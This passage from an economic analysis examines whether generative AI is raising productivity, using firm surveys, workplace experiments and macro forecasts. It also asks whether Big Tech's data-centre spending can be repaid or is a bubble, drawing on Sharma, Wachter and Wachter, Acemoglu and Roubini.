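Spence may well be right about people's welfare, but benefits that nobody pays for do little to solve the problems that Sharma says investors expect AI to fix. Governments cannot tax such benefits, so they don't reduce the public debt, and they earn nothing for the company that built the data centre.

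### What companies report

Unlike national statistics, company surveys can include direct questions about AI. The first difficulty is deciding which firms use it. In late 2025 Sharma put the share of American companies using AI at under 15 per cent, while Gordon (2026) gives a figure of almost 90 per cent in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*.

Much of a gap like this can come from which employers are surveyed and what counts as use. Suppose a town has one hospital with 1,000 staff, which uses AI, and nine shops with five staff each, which don't. Only 10 per cent of the town's employers use AI, but the hospital employs 96 per cent of its workers. A survey that includes every small business will give a far lower figure than one of large corporations. The figure also depends on whether a firm counts as a user when only one employee uses a chatbot.

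*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, is one of the largest surveys of AI's results. Published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, it covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Even if every firm that noticed an effect was a user, fewer than three in ten users noticed one. Across the sample, executives' own use of AI averaged about an hour and a half a week. *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) cites this work in arguing that AI probably isn't behind the American improvement yet.

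They expected more from the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4 per cent, output rising by 0.8 per cent and employment falling by 0.7 per cent. That is nearly half a percentage point of productivity growth a year, about what the United States needs to make up for lower immigration in the earlier illustration. But about half of the gain would come from employing fewer people, and those no longer employed would need to find other work.

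The survey records executives' opinions. If a firm's sales go up and down by 10 per cent a year, its managers are unlikely to notice that AI has made it 1 per cent more productive. Other managers may credit AI with improvements that would have happened anyway, particularly if they bought it themselves. The survey is good evidence that large effects were rare, but it can't rule out small ones, which across thousands of firms would add up to something like Furman's half a point.

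The other surveys have similar results but give less detail. Gordon's article, about the KKR adviser Ming Lu, reports that only 6 per cent of companies see results from AI although almost 90 per cent use it, and attributes this to the way companies are organised. Rogelberg cites a controversial 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study that found only 5 per cent of companies got a meaningful return from their generative AI pilot projects. A pilot can fail to earn a return because the technology is weak or because the company changed nothing else, and these percentages do not separate the two causes.

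Rogelberg's example of Ford shows how both can happen at once. Ford uses AI vision systems in 33 plants, where more than 1,000 cameras carry out millions of inspections. It found that the systems needed more human expertise than it had planned for, and hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Ford is still expanding its use of AI, but for now the extra engineers add to its labor hours.

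Furman sorts firms into three groups, which fits these results. Some have become less productive for now because they employ many people to work out how to use AI, with few results so far. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps 10 per cent have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Large gains at a few companies can therefore have little effect on the average. If firms producing a tenth of the country's output become 10 per cent more productive, while firms producing another tenth become 5 per cent less productive, the overall gain is 0.5 per cent.

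### From single tasks to the whole economy

Experiments give the clearest evidence that AI causes productivity gains, because researchers randomly choose who can use it. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave several hundred professionals writing tasks typical of their work, such as press releases and short reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the time the tasks took by nearly 40 per cent, The Nightly reports. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues ran a similar experiment with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and found productivity gains of 12 to 25 per cent on realistic professional tasks. But consultants with AI did worse than those without it on a problem chosen to be too hard for the model, because many accepted its plausible but wrong answer.

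Today's models are far better than the ones in these experiments, so the gain on a given task is probably larger now. But a task is only part of a job. The Nightly's article puts the share of American working hours that involved generative AI at 5.7 per cent in mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. A rough calculation turns this into a national figure:

gain for the whole economy ≈ share of hours using AI × gain in those hours

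If workers use AI for 5.7 per cent of their hours and gain the same 12 to 25 per cent as the consultants, output per hour would be 0.7 to 1.4 per cent higher than without AI. That is the total effect since generative AI appeared. Spread over two or three years, it would be hard to detect in figures that the BLS can revise by a full percentage point.

Even this is probably too high. Researchers tend to choose tasks with a clear beginning and end, and people at work also have to check what AI produces. Some of the time saved also doesn't show up in the statistics. If a salaried analyst finishes a report by three o'clock and does very little for the rest of the afternoon, the BLS still counts a full day of work. Productivity rises only if she uses the time to produce something else, or if her employer needs fewer paid hours. Allowing for these losses brings the result close to Furman's estimate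 of half a point.

By the same calculation, if the share of hours using AI rose from 5.7 to 20 per cent over four years and the gain per hour stayed the same, AI would add roughly 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth, before subtracting any losses. An effect of that size, sustained for four years, ought to be visible in the official figures.

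## Investment and market figures: whether the gains could repay the spending

AI could make American workers much more productive and still lose its investors a lot of money. According to *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI* (Preda, 2026), Sharma told DW News in October 2026 that people should judge the technology's usefulness separately from its financial return. Consumers can benefit even if few of the companies paying for AI ever profit from it. A gain large enough to repay investors may also arrive after lenders have lost patience.

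### The four Os

Sharma tests for a bubble by checking for overvaluation, over-ownership, over-investment and over-leverage. He applied this test to AI in a December 2025 Financial Times column, *The four ‘O’s that shape a bubble*, and concluded that AI was a bubble at an advanced stage.

As evidence of over-investment, Sharma said that technology investment had passed 6 per cent of US GDP, beating the record set in 2000. The same month, he gave Tangen a figure of about 5 per cent, roughly level with 2000, so the comparison may depend on what counts as technology. The seven largest technology companies had more than doubled their AI spending since 2023, to $380 billion, and he expected it to exceed $660 billion by 2030.

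That projection already looks too low. Wachter and Wachter add up the capital expenditure (capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP (per cent) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

These shares of GDP are slightly too high, because the companies also build abroad. Even so, investment in telecommunications peaked at only about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s. Some of the companies' spending is on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) puts AI's share of the 2026 total at about 75 per cent, or roughly $570 billion. If that share holds, the five companies' AI spending will pass Sharma's 2030 figure in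 2027.

On overvaluation, Sharma said that inflation-adjusted prices rose tenfold over 10 to 15 years in major bubbles, such as gold in the 1970s and internet shares in the 1990s, and that US technology shares had just done the same. He also cited a study of the past century's bubbles, which found that a crash becomes more likely than not once an industry has beaten the market by more than 100 per cent over two years. AI shares were close to that point.

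A tenfold rise doesn't prove much by itself, since a company's shares should rise tenfold if its profits do. Comparing share prices with the size of the economy is more informative. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, divides the total value of American shares by GDP and finds that at the end of September the ratio was well above its dotcom peak. AI-related companies then made up almost half of the S&P 500.

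Sharma cited as evidence of over-ownership that American households held a record 52 per cent of their wealth in shares. Over-leverage was the weakest part of his case, and he conceded that companies and households did not look overindebted. But in his November 2026 column he expected AI-related borrowing to exceed $600 billion for the year, ten times the 2024 level.

### AI's share of American growth

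According to Visit in Rajasthan, Sharma told Tangen that capital spending on AI had accounted for about 40 per cent of US economic growth in 2025. He thought the figure might be 60 per cent if it included spending by richer Americans whose shares had gone up.

This is demand from building data centres. It would exist even if nobody used them, so it is not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. The spending also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If the five companies spent $755 billion in both 2026 and 2027, they would employ just as many builders and engineers in the second year but add nothing to that year's growth.

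Imports reduce the spending's contribution to GDP. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imported equipment from the investment total. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that buys servers from Taiwan, American GDP rises by only $40 million. PIMCO, an investment firm, finds in official data that imports of servers and chips have grown by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data-centre buildings has grown by about $16 billion.

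Wachter and Wachter attribute about a fifth of growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI investment, half the share Sharma does. GDP grew by 2.2 per cent, so AI investment contributed a little over 0.4 percentage points. Even that may overstate AI's contribution if data centres take money and builders from other projects. Sharma wrote in his Foreign Affairs essay (Huxiu's translation) that private spending on data-centre construction rose by about 50 per cent over the past year while all other American construction fell by 5 per cent. Other construction might have fallen anyway, since higher interest rates also hurt house building.

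### Who keeps the gain

Sharma doubts the returns mainly because of competition. Suppose AI could save an insurer $5 million a year in handling claims. A single supplier could charge nearly all of that. If five suppliers have equally good models, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model, perhaps $500,000. The insurer becomes just as productive either way, but the AI industry takes in about a tenth as much.

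Krugman thinks this is already happening. Open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, offer most of the performance of the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. He argues that investors have valued the big AI companies as if each were a future Microsoft, but that some may turn out more like WorldCom, the telecoms company that went bankrupt after the dotcom boom.

Sharma also thinks today's AI prices are artificially low. According to Preda, he said that companies can charge little for AI because finance is cheap and they are willing to bear large losses, and that they are investing before they know what customers will pay. If so, some of the productivity gain is also at risk, because firms that use AI heavily now might use less if prices covered its costs. But running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so a price that loses money now may be profitable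 in two years.

Political opposition could also limit the gain. In the four Os column, Sharma took up the optimists' claim that AI will pay for itself by replacing up to 40 per cent of human tasks, with unemployment perhaps reaching 20 per cent, and asked whether people would accept this. On this view, the savings that would repay investors are the ones voters are least likely to tolerate. But Sharma was working from the optimists' premise. He himself thinks AI moves people between professions without destroying work overall. If he is right, such a backlash is less likely.

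The S&P 500 fell by 4.4 per cent after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such limits would make AI more expensive to supply, though they might also protect companies that have already built data centres.

### The 2 per cent claim

Sharma also said in the DW News interview that, according to historical research, only 2 per cent of companies investing in this technology end up creating value. Preda's report quotes him without naming a study, and no research could have measured how companies investing in modern AI fare in the long run.

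He may have had in mind *Long-Term Shareholder Returns* (2023), in which the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder and his colleagues found that 2.4 per cent of about 64,000 listed companies accounted for all the net wealth that the world's stock markets created between 1990 and 2020. If this is the source, Sharma's version is too strong. The study covers every industry, and many of the other companies also made money for their shareholders, but losses elsewhere cancelled out their gains.

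The figure also counts companies, but repayment depends on dollars. If 98 start-ups fail after spending $10 million each and two survivors become worth $1 billion each, investors as a group have doubled their money. A low success rate is a good reason not to bet on one AI company, but it doesn't show that the industry will lose money.

### Whether the money lasts

In December 2025 Sharma told Tangen that rising interest rates had ended every bubble in history, and that "the slightest sign" of higher rates would end this one. He gave no date, and at the time he was complaining that the Federal Reserve was still cutting rates.

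Interest rates matter more now that the big companies need outside money. In the third quarter of 2025, for the first time, America's largest technology firms spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations, according to the New York Fed's *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). The Institute for New Economic Thinking cites an estimate that cash flow and the high-grade bond market could cover the roughly $700 billion needed for data centres in 2026, but that the more than $1.4 trillion needed in 2030 would exceed what markets can currently provide.

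Higher rates would do little harm to a company like Microsoft. An extra 2 percentage points on $600 billion of new debt costs $12 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of the big five's planned capex. But CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and already loses money, would pay about $1 billion more a year once it had refinanced its roughly $50 billion of debt at rates 2 points higher. Sharma expects trouble to start with borrowers like CoreWeave and spread. In his November column he argued that a few tens of billions of dollars of debt could bring down the whole AI system.

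Much of what he described later happened. Bond yields jumped in 2026, and by mid-October AI shares were falling on fears that rising rates would hurt AI investment, as CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) reports. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 15 per cent in a day and its bonds fell to distressed prices. Sharma agreed that this was the start of the bubble bursting, but said it could take months or even years. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 fell by more than 4 per cent (The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026)).

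Rates were not the only cause. Nouriel Roubini emphasises Jensen Huang's brief removal as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the data-centre votes also had little to do with rates. Funding has also continued. Anthropic still floated on the stock market, although Roubini notes that its shares soared for only a day. Sharma identified the right danger a year in advance, but his phrase "the slightest sign" was too strong.

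His historical rule is also weaker than it sounds, because rates have often risen without ending a boom, even if every bubble ended as rates rose. Rates can also rise because investors expect faster growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the prospect of further AI breakthroughs raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point.

### How large a gain the spending needs

Wachter and Wachter assume that managers are not wasting their shareholders' money and calculate how much more productive the AI sector would have to become for the investment to break even.

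They start with the five companies' $155 billion of capex in 2022. If equipment wears out or becomes obsolete at 25 per cent a year, and this spending only replaced it, the companies owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they are on course to spend $2,452 billion, almost four times as much. In the model, companies replace a year's wear, enlarge their stock of equipment to *m* times its old size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

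0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m* = 2,452 ÷ 620

The model gives *m* ≈ 2.7. It assumes a company buys equipment until the last piece earns just enough to cover its wear and the return investors require. Doubling productivity doubles the amount of equipment that meets this standard, so companies that want 2.7 times as much equipment must expect productivity to be 2.7 times as high. The result depends partly on future spending. If capital spending in 2027 only matched 2026, *m* would be about 2.4.

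Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) describes this as productivity nearly tripling, but the factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3 per cent of American output before the boom. For the whole economy, it means about 5.4 per cent more GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. The model's scenarios with larger gains, of 20 and 58 per cent, need further breakthroughs that the spending up to 2027 doesn't require.

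The calculation shows what managers would have to believe to justify the spending, and those beliefs may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment could be a bubble, or a race in which each company spends as if it will win customers that only one of them can have.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) offers a simple condition that turns the requirement into sales:

annual AI revenue ≥ cost of equipment ÷ years of useful life + running costs + cost of capital × money invested

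The stock of equipment, at 2.7 times its old size, is worth about $1,670 billion. With a four-year life and the 15 per cent return that Wachter and Wachter assume, it has to bring in about $420 billion a year for replacement and $250 billion a year for investors, before paying for electricity or wages. If the chips lasted only three years, the annual total would rise from about $670 billion to $810 billion.

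### Whether any forecast is high enough

Two well-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use the same formula. Daron Acemoglu introduced it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into it in *AI and Growth* (2024):

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

The share of tasks affected is the share that AI could do multiplied by the fraction worth handing over. The cost saving is the saving in labour multiplied by labour's share of costs. These inputs approximately reproduce the published results:

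| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, median | Aghion and Bunel, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do (per cent) | 20 | 60 | 68 |
| Of those, worth handing over (per cent) | 23 | 50 | 80 |
| Saving in labour (per cent) | 27 | 40 | 40 |
| Labour's share of costs (per cent) | 54 | 57 | 57 |
| TFP gain over ten years (per cent) | 0.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |

The median is ten times Acemoglu's forecast because the differences in the inputs multiply, though no single input is more than about three times as large as his. Acemoglu's numbers now look too low. His estimate of labour savings comes from experiments with early chatbots, and the 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision. If Furman is right that AI has already added half a percentage point to productivity, most of the gain Acemoglu forecast for the decade has already happened.

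Over seven years, Acemoglu's rate adds about 0.5 per cent to productivity, far below the 5.4 per cent of GDP that Wachter and Wachter's result implies. Aghion and Bunel's median adds 4.9 per cent, which is close, and their highest estimate adds 9 per cent. The comparison is rough, because a gain in TFP usually attracts more investment, so GDP rises by more than TFP does. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, describes a "substantial" scenario in which GDP rises by 8 per cent by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to annual growth by then, which is too little.

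Some forecasts show a total gain large enough to repay the spending, but none shows that the AI companies would be repaid. The forecasts add up gains across the whole economy, most of which go to the firms that use AI and to their customers. In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, the gain has to appear in the AI sector's own output. To be repaid, the AI companies would have to keep nearly all of Aghion and Bunel's median gain. If they kept half, the total gain would have to be almost 11 per cent by 2030, which is more than Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate before any extra investment. This supports treating productivity and returns separately, as Sharma does.

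### Roubini's case and the growth of AI revenue

Roubini, who became famous for predicting the 2008 crisis, is the best-known economist on the other side. In *The AI boom is not a bubble*, Roubini (2026) accepted that some worries about AI finance were valid but argued that people had exaggerated the risk of an unsustainable bubble. He made this argument in December 2026, after the S&P 500 had fallen by 10 per cent and the Nasdaq-100 had briefly fallen by 20 per cent.

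He expects US potential growth to reach 4 per cent by the end of the decade, helped by robotics, quantum computing and other technologies as well as AI. Fortune (2025) explains that faster economic growth should make profits grow faster too, so share prices that look high today may be reasonable. In a paper quoted in The Irish Times' *How Dr Gloom became Dr Boom* (2025), he adds that faster growth would also make America's debts easier to sustain. If growth climbed evenly from 2 per cent in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2030, the economy would end up about 6 per cent larger than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent, enough to meet Wachter and Wachter's requirement in total.

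But 4 per cent is an unusually high forecast. Goldman Sachs expects potential growth of only 2.3 per cent in the early 2030s, according to Fortune. Even 4 per cent may not justify the share prices of early 2026. In May the S&P 500 paid dividends of about 1 per cent of its price. Wachter and Wachter calculate that dividends would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year after inflation, indefinitely, for investors to earn a real return of 8 per cent. If dividends grew only at the 4 per cent Roubini forecasts for the economy, investors would earn about 5 per cent. Share buybacks could add to that return, and some investors would accept 5 per cent, but they would have little protection if growth fell short.

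AI companies' revenue is better evidence for the optimists because the companies have already earned it. Sharma himself puts it at three times what earlier digital technologies brought in at the same stage, and customers would not keep paying for something useless.

However, some of this revenue is money that the seller invested in its customer. For example, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Sales like these can continue only while investors keep supplying the money, whereas an insurer that pays for AI out of what it saves on claims can keep paying after the boom ends.

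Costs are growing quickly too. Sharma said in October that global AI spending had passed $1 trillion, and that the leading laboratories' revenue was rising but still far below spending. A company whose revenue covers a quarter of its costs can break even in two years if revenue doubles annually and costs stay flat. If its costs also double every year, it never breaks even and its annual loss doubles too. The five big companies' capex is set to roughly double in 2026, then rise 44 per cent in 2027, so revenue has to grow faster than that to start closing the gap.
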